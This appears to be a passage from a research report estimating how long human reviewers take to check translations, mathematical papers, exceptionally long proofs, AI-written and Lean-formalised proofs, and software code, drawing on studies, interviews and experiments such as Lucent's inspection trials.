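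These comparisons show how much time a machine's draft saves a translator, but a client who already has the draft needs to know how many words a translator can check in an hour. The clearest hourly figures come from older systems.

*Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compares translators of banking and finance texts with and without machine translation. Both groups could reuse earlier translations from a database, and the study discounted the words they reused. Machine translation raised output from 585 to 934 words an hour from German to French, or 60 per cent. From German to Italian, output rose from 453 to 495 words an hour, only 9 per cent. The finished texts received similar ratings either way.

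Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, had 15 professionals edit Czech translations of English news, legal, audit and technical texts. Thirteen machine translation systems of varying quality produced most of the drafts. The software they worked in recorded how long each person looked at a passage before the first change and how long they then spent editing. Average times for the different drafts ranged from about 6 to 12 seconds a word, or 300 to 600 words an hour.

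In this experiment, editors made fewer changes to the output of better systems, but they did not reliably do less work. A translator has to compare every sentence with the original, even those that need no correction, and errors in meaning can be hard to notice in a fluent sentence. The time measurements were also noisy. Some editors took breaks mid-document, so the researchers capped thinking time at ten seconds a word, which they acknowledge has a large effect on the results.

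In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 professionals editing translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch. Three-quarters of the translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The fastest Dutch translators processed more than 300 characters a minute. At six characters a word, including the space, that is over 3,000 words an hour.

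| Study | Work | Words an hour | Pages an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadehra and colleagues | Correcting English sentences | 1,885 | 7.5 |
| Vadehra and colleagues | The same, after grammar software | 2,156 to 2,293 | 8.6 to 9.2 |
| *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* | German to French | 934 | 3.7 |
| *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* | German to Italian | 495 | 2.0 |
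| Zouhar and colleagues | English to Czech | 300 to 600 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Sarti and colleagues | English to Dutch, fastest translators | Over 3,000 | Over 12 |

Much of this range reflects differences between people. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, translators who were fast in a trial session stayed fast throughout, whichever highlights they saw. A statistical model explained 93 per cent of the variation in editing time when it included factors such as the individual translator and passage, and 41 per cent without them. A schedule based on an average rate could be badly wrong for a particular translator.

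The effect of highlights also depended on the type of text. When Sarti and colleagues compared the same translators with and without highlights, two-thirds were slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds were faster on social media posts. The researchers suggest that translators check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, whereas they can fix a highlighted style problem quickly.

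Newer machine translation can still need heavy editing. In *APEX-VW*, Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) had two professionals edit Spanish translations of seven British health service documents, totalling 42,108 words, to publication standard. A third then proofread them. Two documents translated by a system based on GPT-5 needed 34 and 39 edits per 100 words, compared with 6 to 10 for documents translated by DeepL and ModernMT.

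This doesn't show that GPT-5 translated worse, because each system translated different documents, and one person edited all the lightly changed texts while the other edited all the heavily changed ones. The second editor may have preferred to rewrite more. Escribe and colleagues report no editing times, so their figures can't be converted into an hourly rate.

Some of the corrections were repetitive. In one document, the machine translated all 35 instances of "virtual ward" the same way, but the editors wanted a different term. In another, it translated the phrase in several ways, so the editor had to choose one and apply it consistently. Each correction of this kind is easy, but missing one leaves the document inconsistent.

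### Errors that remain

Sarti and colleagues also asked other translators to mark errors in 148 passages before and after editing. Editors who worked without highlights reduced the average number of major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. Minor errors fell by less than a fifth in both languages. These are net changes, so the remaining errors could include some that the editors introduced.

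The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as wrong numbers and reversed meanings. Without highlights, the six translators fixed 44 per cent of them on average. One error changed a study's finding of no significant differences into a finding of significant differences, and three of the six left it that way. Three of the four wrong acronyms were not fixed by any of the translators.

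Highlights raised the share of errors fixed to between 60 and 63 per cent. One highlighting method marked all 13 errors in both languages, yet the translators who used it left 40 per cent uncorrected. Several translators complained that the highlights often marked correct words, which may have led them to ignore the other highlights. With only 13 errors and six translators in each group, the percentages are rough.

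Slower translators didn't improve the text more than faster ones. All the translators chose their own pace, though, which limits what the comparison can show about the effect of speed, as it did for code inspection.

Translation companies often have a second person revise the edited text. Zouhar and colleagues gave their post-edited translations to 17 reviewers and told them to fix true errors but leave matters of preference alone. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the reviewers' versions averaged 0.93 similarity to the text they received, while the first editors' versions averaged 0.75 similarity to the machine drafts.

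A small second round of changes doesn't prove that the text was nearly clean. The reviewers also made few changes to unedited output from one of the best machine systems (similarity score 0.92), while the first editors had changed output from the same system much more (0.80). Either the first editors made many optional changes or the reviewers missed errors that the first editors would have fixed, and similarity scores can't distinguish the two. The reviewers changed a professional human translation (0.87) more than the unedited machine output.

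### Fact-checking and AI-written prose

None of these studies timed fact-checking. It should usually take longer than correcting the wording, because a fact-checker has to find the evidence elsewhere, while a post-editor has the original beside the translation and someone correcting grammar often needs only the sentence. The studies also didn't time editors on prose that an AI had composed from scratch, and the Editorial Freelancers Association's chart has no category for it.

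The chart lists fact-checking at 25 pages an hour, but that pace can't be reconciled with the prices beside it. The low and high ends of the range are also identical, which suggests that very few people answered. Planning a job from this figure would be unwise.

Pages are probably the wrong unit for fact-checking, because the time depends on how many claims a page makes and how long each takes to verify. At an illustrative five minutes per claim, a checker would get through six pages an hour with two claims per page, but only one and a half with eight. The time per claim could be much lower for a report that links each claim to the right passage in a source. A citation to a source that doesn't exist could take far longer, because the checker has to search long enough to be confident that it isn't there.

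## Hours that referees spend on mathematical papers

Unlike copyeditors and translators, referees of mathematical papers decide whether a text is true. When a mathematician submits a paper, a journal editor sends it to an expert in the same field. This referee judges whether the result is new, correct and interesting, and writes a report recommending acceptance, revision or rejection. The referee usually knows the author's name but is anonymous to the author.

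Most journals ask for only one full report. One editor Greiffenhagen interviewed said that refereeing a paper well is almost as hard as writing one, and another called a second report a waste of effort. Editors seek more reports for especially important results, for leading journals, or for papers that combine methods from different fields. When a paper has only one referee, researchers can't compare verdicts the way they could when several teams of lawyers reviewed the same documents.

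### Importance before correctness

Leading journals ask senior experts for a "quick opinion" on a paper's importance before anyone checks the proofs. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, dates this practice to the early 2000s. One editor expected the expert to spend one to five minutes, and another thought half an hour was enough to get a good idea of the paper's significance. If the opinion is favourable, the editor asks someone else, often a younger mathematician, to check the proofs.

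Journals save a great deal of expert time by getting quick opinions on papers before sending any to referees, because they reject most papers for lack of interest rather than for mistakes. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, asks two experts to spend half an hour each on every paper, and sends 12 of the papers to one referee each, who takes nine hours. It uses 100 + 108 = 208 hours of expert time, whereas sending all 100 papers to referees would use 900. A rejection from such a journal is therefore weak evidence of whether the proofs were sound, since quite possibly nobody checked them.

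The editors blamed the change on a growing number of papers. The experts they wanted to consult used to receive about one paper every six months, but now received too many to write a full report on each. One senior mathematician received three requests for quick opinions during a one-hour interview. Faster rejections increased submissions further, because authors lost little time by trying a top journal first. A few editors thought the system was collapsing, but more said it was under stress and still working.

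Greiffenhagen doesn't count papers or referees, so the size of the shortage is unknown. The interviews also took place before AI systems could write research papers in mathematics. If these systems increase submissions, quick opinions can screen out the uninteresting papers, but every interesting one will still need a referee who can spend a day or more on it.

### Hours per paper

Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours a paper, but many remembered much longer cases. One called 50 hours "not unusual", and another recalled doing nothing else for about six weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 240 hours, roughly 25 times the average.

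These figures come from memory. Greiffenhagen also collected 100 technical reports, in which referees give their findings on the proofs, but didn't use them to measure working time. Most of the interviewees were senior editors, many at highly ranked journals, and some believed that younger referees read more thoroughly, so the average for the people who do much of the proof checking could well be higher.

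Surveys of researchers in all fields give somewhat lower figures. In *Peer Review* (Ware, 2008), a survey for a group of publishers' associations, reviewers reported a median of 5 hours and a mean of 8.5. In *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey from the summer of 2021, the median was 4 hours for a first review and 2 hours for a revised version. That survey recruited its 354 respondents by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the questionnaire on to people they know. Of the respondents who named a country, 44 per cent were in Canada, so the sample may not represent reviewers in general.

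Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimate that reviewers worldwide spent about 131 million hours reviewing in 2020, assuming 6 hours per review. They based this assumption on earlier surveys and lowered it a little because people tend to overestimate how much they work. They looked for an objective measure but found only the average length of a review, about 390 words, which can't be converted into hours.

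The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, uses its evaluation form to ask evaluators how many hours they spent, so they have less time to forget. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports a median of 8 hours, a mean of 9.6 and a range of 3 to 32.

| Source | Work | Hours | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greiffenhagen | Refereeing in mathematics | 8 to 10 on average | Recalled |
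| Greiffenhagen | Long cases in mathematics | 50, and about 240 | Recalled, the second converted from six weeks |
| Ware | Review in all fields | Median 5, mean 8.5 | Recalled |
| *Scientific sinkhole* | First review in all fields | Median 4 | Recalled |
| Aczel and colleagues | Review in all fields | 6 | Assumed |
| Reinstein | Evaluation for The Unjournal | Median 8, mean 9.6 | Recalled on the form |

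Nobody timed any of this refereeing. Figures for lawyers' and translators' hours often come from software that records when they open and close a document, but referees work unpaid and alone, and have no reason to keep a log.

Greiffenhagen concludes that refereeing seems to take much longer in mathematics than in other disciplines, where reported times range from two to six hours. The size of the gap depends on what the mathematicians meant by "on average", because a few very long reviews can raise the mean far above the median, as they did in Ware's survey. If they were reporting a mean, their 8 to 10 hours is hardly more than Ware's mean of 8.5. If they were describing a typical paper, they take about twice as long as the medians of 4 and 5 hours.

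### What referees read closely

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors and received 13 replies. Six of the eleven editors who answered a question about proofs thought the referee should check every proof in detail, and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that, realistically, checking some would be acceptable. The editors' answers about how many hours the check for correctness should take ranged from 5 to 80, and many declined to answer because the time depends so much on the paper.

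The editors also estimated what share of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average estimate was 52 per cent, with editors of top journals averaging 61 per cent and editors of middling ones 43 per cent. These are impressions from a handful of people, and an editor learns that a referee missed an error only if someone later finds it.

Greiffenhagen's interviewees find the key steps by first working out the structure of the argument, then looking for the few places it depends on. An expert who has tried to solve the same problem often knows in advance where the difficulty is. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because the decisive step had to be there. Referees work through the key steps slowly and pass over steps that use a familiar technique in a familiar way.

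Referees read some passages closely because they look suspicious. A theorem may seem too strong for the methods used to prove it, or conflict with what the referee knows from other papers. A sudden drop in detail can also be a warning. Another shortcut is to test a theorem on examples. *How to referee a math paper* recommends this over careful reading of the proof for finding mistakes in a theorem. In the false theorems its author had seen, the mistake was in the statement, not the proof.

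Greiffenhagen summarises similar evidence from Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians. Referees typically compared a paper's results with what they already knew and checked in detail only those that seemed surprising or suspicious.

This is an efficient use of ten hours if most serious errors occur at the difficult steps, but they may not. Authors have usually worked hardest on those steps, and the errors that survive are ones they couldn't see, perhaps in passages that everyone considers routine. One interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent and "simply believed the second part".

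Referees seldom find an error that destroys a proof. More often they reach a step they can't follow and report a gap, without knowing whether the author left out something easy or something false. The author then supplies the missing argument, sometimes after several rounds, or withdraws the paper. In rare cases the author and the referee never agree. One interviewee and a colleague had spent several weeks on a paper they believed was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

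Referees find few fatal errors, perhaps because papers contain few, or perhaps because referees miss them. Interviewees thought that large mistakes were rare in published papers, but said that authors find more of the errors in their own papers than anyone else does, often when they try to use the result again. One interviewee had withdrawn a paper from a leading journal just before publication, after noticing a serious mistake that the referee had missed.

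In their reports, some referees certify that everything in the paper is correct, some say only that they found no mistakes, and some admit that they didn't check every detail. Editors occasionally ask for a second report when the first gives little detail, but more often they publish the paper because they have already kept the author waiting for months.

### Hours per page

Converting hours per paper into a review rate requires the papers' lengths, which the interviewees didn't give. Geist and colleagues treated 20 pages as the length of an average research paper in their questionnaire. The interviewee who believed the second part of a paper described its 34 pages as very long. The table divides the reported hours by 10 pages (for a short paper), 20 pages and 34 pages.

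| Hours spent | 10 pages | 20 pages | 34 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 minutes a page | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

For a 20-page paper, the usual 8 to 10 hours come to 24 to 30 minutes a page, or 2 to 2.5 pages an hour. The 5 to 80 hours that the editors expect would be 15 minutes to 4 hours a page. Papers that take 50 hours are probably longer than average as well as harder, so assuming 20 pages, which gives 2.5 hours a page, may overstate their time per page.

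Referees don't spend equal time on every page, so half an hour a page would be a misleading figure for the speed of careful checking. Suppose a referee spends nine hours on a 20-page paper, including one hour writing the report. Six pages contain the decisive steps and take an hour each. The other 14 pages share the remaining two hours, or less than nine minutes each. The average, including the time spent on the report, is 27 minutes a page, but hardly any page took about that long.

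An hour a page also fits a remark about much harder reading. Geist and colleagues quote the mathematician Thomas Hales on a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren, which Hales would have felt "very fortunate" to work through in a year. Aczel and colleagues put an American working year at 1,767 hours, so Hales's hope amounts to about an hour a page with no time for anything else. For a very technical text, then, an hour a page is an optimistic pace for full understanding. (Hales was describing a hope, and the proof is far from typical.)

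At that pace, a complete check of a 20-page paper would take 20 hours, about twice what referees say they spend. A referee new to the subject would also need context time, the F in the first section's formula. Editors avoid most of this context time by choosing referees who already know the field. One interviewee estimated that for some papers, perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details.

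### Relying on the author's record

Referees also save time by trusting authors who have been right before. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the process would break down if every paper received the scrutiny given to a new PhD's work. The trust has limits, since referees read more closely when a well-known author moves into an unfamiliar area, and some authors have a reputation for sloppy papers.

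In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience whether it was "not uncommon" for them to be very confident in a submitted proof because they trusted its author. Thirty-nine per cent agreed and 41 per cent disagreed. When 118 mathematicians were given a similar statement about published proofs in respected journals, 83 per cent agreed.

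The 118 came from top American departments. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), which presents the survey, concludes that refereeing and reading a published proof are substantially different activities. But Dreher and Heinze (2018) point out that more than half of the 118 had never refereed a paper and only 28 per cent were faculty members. Part of the difference between 83 and 39 per cent may therefore reflect experience. Experienced mathematicians might trust a famous name less in both situations.

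In an experiment described by Weber and colleagues, researchers showed 190 mathematicians the same argument and told half of them that it came from J. E. Littlewood, a famous mathematician. That half rated it 17 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale than the others did. The argument wasn't a full proof, and the effect disappeared when the mathematicians judged actual proofs. Those proofs were fairly simple, so the readers may not have needed a name to judge them, but a referee facing 50 difficult pages has more reason to rely on the author's name.

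An AI system that writes a proof is most like a human author nobody has heard of. Referees told Greiffenhagen that with such authors they ask whether the claims are true at all, and whether methods of this kind could prove them. The average of 8 to 10 hours includes papers by trusted authors, so it is probably too low for a machine-written paper of the same length. An AI system could build a track record, but its developer may replace it before that record is long. Success in one branch of mathematics would also be weak evidence about another, as it is for people.

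Machine authorship also weakens the usual reasons for reading charitably. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Psychology of Peer Review* (2025) advises referees who find an apparent counterexample to check whether the authors exclude similar cases elsewhere. If so, they probably forgot to state a condition. That reasoning works for a machine's paper too, but the guide also reminds referees that authors have invested months or years in their work, and a machine may have written its paper in an afternoon. A machine's prose may also stay fluent throughout, so the referee can no longer use careless writing as a warning sign.

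The person who submits the paper could vouch for it instead. Greiffenhagen's interviewees all held the author primarily responsible for correctness, and some complained about young mathematicians who submit results they aren't sure of and leave the referee to find the errors. Someone who submits a machine's proof unread does the same. If the submitter does read it, the referee can again rely on a person's reputation, but the submitter then spends the hours of checking.

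A referee can get missing steps from a machine immediately, whereas a human author may need months. This reduces the calendar time of a review more than the hours of work, because someone still has to read each new passage, and repairing one gap sometimes changes the argument elsewhere.

A computer-checked proof is a better substitute for the author's record, since a program has verified every step, including the routine ones that referees skip. The referee still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. According to *How to referee a math paper*, human authors also write theorems that don't mean what they intended, and trying examples is still a good way to find such errors.

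## How long proofs of exceptional size took to check

Mathematicians say they spend eight to ten hours refereeing a typical paper, but teams of experts have spent months or years checking a few famous proofs. People recorded these cases because the theorems were important or the proofs unusually long, so they show how long a thorough check can take but are a poor guide to the usual time.

### Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

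According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993 and submitted a manuscript of about 200 pages. Most papers get one referee, but the journal's editor, Barry Mazur, chose six and gave each a part to check.

Nicholas Katz received about 70 pages and brought in a second reader, Luc Illusie. Katz later recalled spending July and August doing nothing but checking the text line by line, and asking Wiles a question almost every day. Wiles answered most of the questions quickly, but in late August Katz asked about a step that turned out to have a serious gap. Wiles and a former student, Richard Taylor, needed until September 1994 to find a way round it. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the repaired proof as two papers in May 1995, nearly two years after the announcement.

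If Katz worked 40 hours a week, his two months of checking took about 350 hours, or five hours a page. Ordinary refereeing takes half an hour a page, a tenth as long, and Katz's figure excludes Illusie's time. If the other referees had read at Katz's pace, the whole manuscript would have taken about 1,000 hours. Most of the two years was spent repairing the proof.

According to Simon Singh's *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997), Katz had heard Wiles explain the same argument in lectures that spring without noticing the gap. Though an expert, he found this fatal error only when he read the argument line by line, more slowly than a lecture allows. The lectures may have helped, since he already knew the argument by the summer.

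### Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data, because he had used a computer to work through a very large number of cases.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, who ran a seminar on Hales's proof. They checked many claims and found each one correct. After four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor Robert MacPherson told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal still published a shortened version in 2005.

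Nobody seems to have counted the referees' hours. If each referee had spent only one day a month on the proof, the total would have been about 4,600 hours over the four years, or 18 hours a page. The 99 per cent figure was the referees' impression, so it can't be used as a detection yield.

Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to turn the whole argument into a computer-checked proof. It ran from 2003 to 2014, and the paper presenting the result has 22 authors. At the outset, Hales estimated that the work would take about 20 person-years. That is about 35,000 hours, or 140 hours for each page of the original text, at the 1,767 working hours a year that Aczel and colleagues use. The estimate is a forecast rather than a record of time worked, and it covers writing the formal proof as well as checking it. During the project, the team published a list of errors in the original, all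 of which it could correct.

AI systems have since made this kind of translation much faster. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Formalising and verifying OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow took another 17 hours of machine work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

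The Fermat formalisation has about 100,000 lines of code for each published page. Most of that length probably comes from the large body of earlier theorems that Wiles and Taylor built on. Their referees could take those theorems as given, but a formal proof has to include everything that isn't already in a library.

### AI-written proofs that people checked by hand

Mathematicians can still read some AI-written proofs in the ordinary way. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, related to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Prominent mathematicians verified the argument and wrote a companion paper.

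Checking can be quick for a reader who already knows the problem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen guesses that checking the calculations in an OpenAI proof that starts where one of Yuen's papers stopped might take "an afternoon". Most other people would need much more time to learn the context. Yuen also says that checking the calculations would not explain why anyone would have tried this approach, which a reader who wants to build on the proof also needs to understand.

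A large batch of papers is harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Three of them, none with computer-checked code, were retracted within weeks because of a sign error. At nine hours each, refereeing all 722 would take about 6,500 hours.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

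Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean can't verify that the formal statement of the theorem is the one its author meant, so people have to check that. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk."

Xena gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
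```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof. A worse mistake produces a statement that is true and says the wrong thing:

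```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0)
    (hn : 2 - n < 0) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  absurd hn (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

This version requires a, b and c to be positive, and its last line is a complete and valid proof. The error is in the condition 2 − n < 0, which looks equivalent to n > 2. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean returns 0 when a subtraction would otherwise give a negative result. For example, 2 − 5 is 0. No value of n can therefore meet the condition, and the theorem is valid only because it applies to no numbers.

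A Lean file can also contain an unproved assumption. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) uses an axiom under which every statement counts as proved. Van Doorn did this openly, to state a long theorem without proving it, but the same line buried in a large program would make the final result worthless.

Software can do nearly all the work of finding such assumptions. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a proof depends on. It also shows any use of `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, as Adam Mickiewicz University's *Introduction to Lean* explains. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, describes the tool Comparator, which checks a proof against a separate file containing the intended theorem. The user lists the permitted axioms, and the example settings allow only three standard ones. Comparator can also run the proof through a second checker, in case the first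 has a fault.

These tools are useful only if someone compares the formal theorem with the claim in the paper. About 290 of the theorems that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 cases (13 per cent) did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

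Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its Fermat proof, but the author's own computer soon ran out of memory. The proof's 13 million lines compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Yang–Mills committee

In the autumn of 2026, five experts had to check whether a formal theorem matched a claim. On 26 October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. The company had approached a group of physicists and mathematicians chaired by David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say they had neither expected nor asked for the claim, and thought it their responsibility to check it before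 distributing it.

The committee relied on the computer to check that the proof was valid. In an earlier statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also comparing the formal version with the informal one.

This check found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean had correctly verified the proof, but the proof established less than OpenAI had announced. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that proof checkers do not test for.

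The committee put the Lean proof online on 10 November with part of the material still missing, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026). A few days earlier, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) had reported that another 1,147 pages would have to wait. By 25 November, 30 days after OpenAI's announcement, the committee had checked and reported on the first submission.

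The statements of 3 and 25 November give no working hours. If all five members had worked on nothing else for those 30 days, at 40 hours a week, they would have spent about 860 reviewer-hours in total. The true figure is probably much lower because they presumably had other work, though they may have started before the announcement. At an hour a page, each reader would need 1,147 hours to read all 1,147 pages, which is more than the 860 hours for all five members combined.

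Mathematicians criticised the committee for holding the proof back. Douglas and colleagues replied that the weak theorem and the missing credit were good reasons for a short, fixed delay, but that the physics community should set the policy. Meanwhile, they released everything else they had, marking each item as unassessed.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The longest formalised proof concerns finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. Mathematicians proved that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

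About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. Its length is usually given as 15,000 pages, though according to Scientific American some people put it closer to 10,000. Referees checked the articles separately over several decades. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap, which a 1,221-page work closed in 2004, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

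In October 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. If all of them had worked eight hours a day for all 24 days, they would have spent about 6,000 hours, or 3.4 working years. That is a sixth of Hales's estimate for Flyspeck, for a proof 60 times as long, although it excludes any preparation before the 24 days.

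The agents found many small errors in the published articles, such as misprints and missing conditions, and 34 more important problems that they had to resolve, about one for every 440 pages. All 34 had survived refereeing and decades of use. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Huxiu dates to 1986. Axiom's proof uses a different argument, so the classification still holds.

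#### How much a person still has to read

A person needs to check only about 5,600 of the 43.1 million lines, or one in every 7,700, to trust the classification. Xena reports that these lines contain all the definitions that determine what the final theorem means, out of more than 250,000 lines that the theorem's file draws on. Most of the sporadic groups still had no definition in Mathlib, the library that Lean experts have checked by hand, so Axiom's theorem relies on definitions from an AI-generated library.

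| Formal theorem | Lines of Lean written | Lines to read for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | A few |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 | Up to all of them |

At 200 lines an hour, the pace Kemerer and Paulk tested on code, 5,600 lines would take 28 hours to read. That pace is probably too fast for definitions of unfamiliar groups, where one wrong exponent can define a different group. If a page holds 40 lines and takes an hour, the reading would take 140 hours, compared with 15,000 hours for the original proof at the same pace. The reader would have to know both Lean and group theory, which adds context time for most people.

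The Xena post says that by mid-November its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. It treats the proof itself as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved.

This argument is good at ruling out definitions that leave something out, but not ones that are too broad. If the definition of a sporadic group were so loose that every group met it, the theorem would be true but worthless. An error that large is very unlikely here, because proving something trivial would not take 43 million lines. A definition that let in a few extra groups would be harder to notice.

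Further proofs about the definitions could catch such errors. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves that each group is simple and how many elements it has. If someone also proved that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups, a person would have much less to check by eye. The other 11 sporadic groups would still need the same constructions and proofs.

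A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Until someone proves or disproves it, a mistake in those lines could easily go unnoticed unless an expert reads them or tests the definitions on known cases.

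## Experiments on how many errors reviewers find

Nobody can calculate the referees' detection yield from the 34 important problems that Axiom's agents found in the articles on finite simple groups, because nobody knows how many other errors the referees caught before publication. Experimenters can measure yield by planting errors in a work before review. They can also assign review procedures at random and compare what reviewers find with each one.

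### What each design can show

If a researcher plants ten errors in a program and a reader finds six, the yield is 60 per cent, though the yield for accidental errors may differ.

Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of a review procedure from the effect of difficult code, which they can't do with company records. If team size is assigned at random, large and small teams get difficult code about equally often, so any clear difference in what they find must come from team size or luck. Researchers can compare defects found per line without knowing how many defects the code contains, because each procedure is used on code with about the same number on average. The comparison shows which procedure finds more defects, but not what share of them it finds.

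### Random team sizes at Lucent

Porter and colleagues used random assignment for the 88 inspections of Lucent's compiler. From June 1994 to December 1995, each new piece of code went to either one team or two teams that worked separately. Each team had one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began. Siy, one of the researchers, joined the project to run the experiment and sat in on nearly all the meetings.

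| Arrangement | Inspections | Median working days from request to meeting |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7 | About 10 |
| One team of two | 26 | About 10 |
| One team of four | 13 | About 10 |
| Two single reviewers, no repair between | 18 | About 10 |
| Two single reviewers, repair between | 5 | About 10 |
| Two teams of two, no repair between | 15 | About 10 |
| Two teams of two, repair between | 4 | 20 |

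Single reviewers found fewer defects per line than teams of two or four, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams made no difference to the defect rate. Since effort rose with the number of reviewers, Porter and colleagues suggested that Lucent could save a good deal of work by cutting its usual team from four to two.

When two teams of two reviewed the code and developers had to make repairs between the two reviews, the elapsed time before the meeting doubled. Only four inspections used this arrangement, but the developers also disliked it because they normally left repairs for quiet periods. Early in 1995, the project dropped both arrangements that required repairs, as well as inspections by a single reviewer.

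Stopping some arrangements early could have distorted the comparison, because inspections found a median of 18 defects per 1,000 lines in the first three months and 10 after that. This should have helped the single reviewers, who worked only in the earlier part of the project, but they still found the fewest defects.

The finding of no difference between two and four reviewers is less certain. Porter and colleagues had simulated the experiment and concluded that five inspections of each kind could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in yield. But their simulated code had an average of at least 53 defects per 1,000 lines, or 16 in a typical piece of 300 lines. The real inspections found a median of 12 per 1,000 lines, or fewer than four per piece. Unless the reviewers missed more than three-quarters of the defects, the real code had fewer defects than the simulated code, which makes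 differences between teams harder to detect.

In their later analysis, Porter and colleagues adjusted for the code and for two influential reviewers, and the size and number of teams still had no significant effect on the defects found. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, attributes about 2 per cent of the variation to how teams were arranged and about 50 per cent to the code and the people reading it. Lucent would probably have benefited more from choosing two reviewers carefully than from adding two more.

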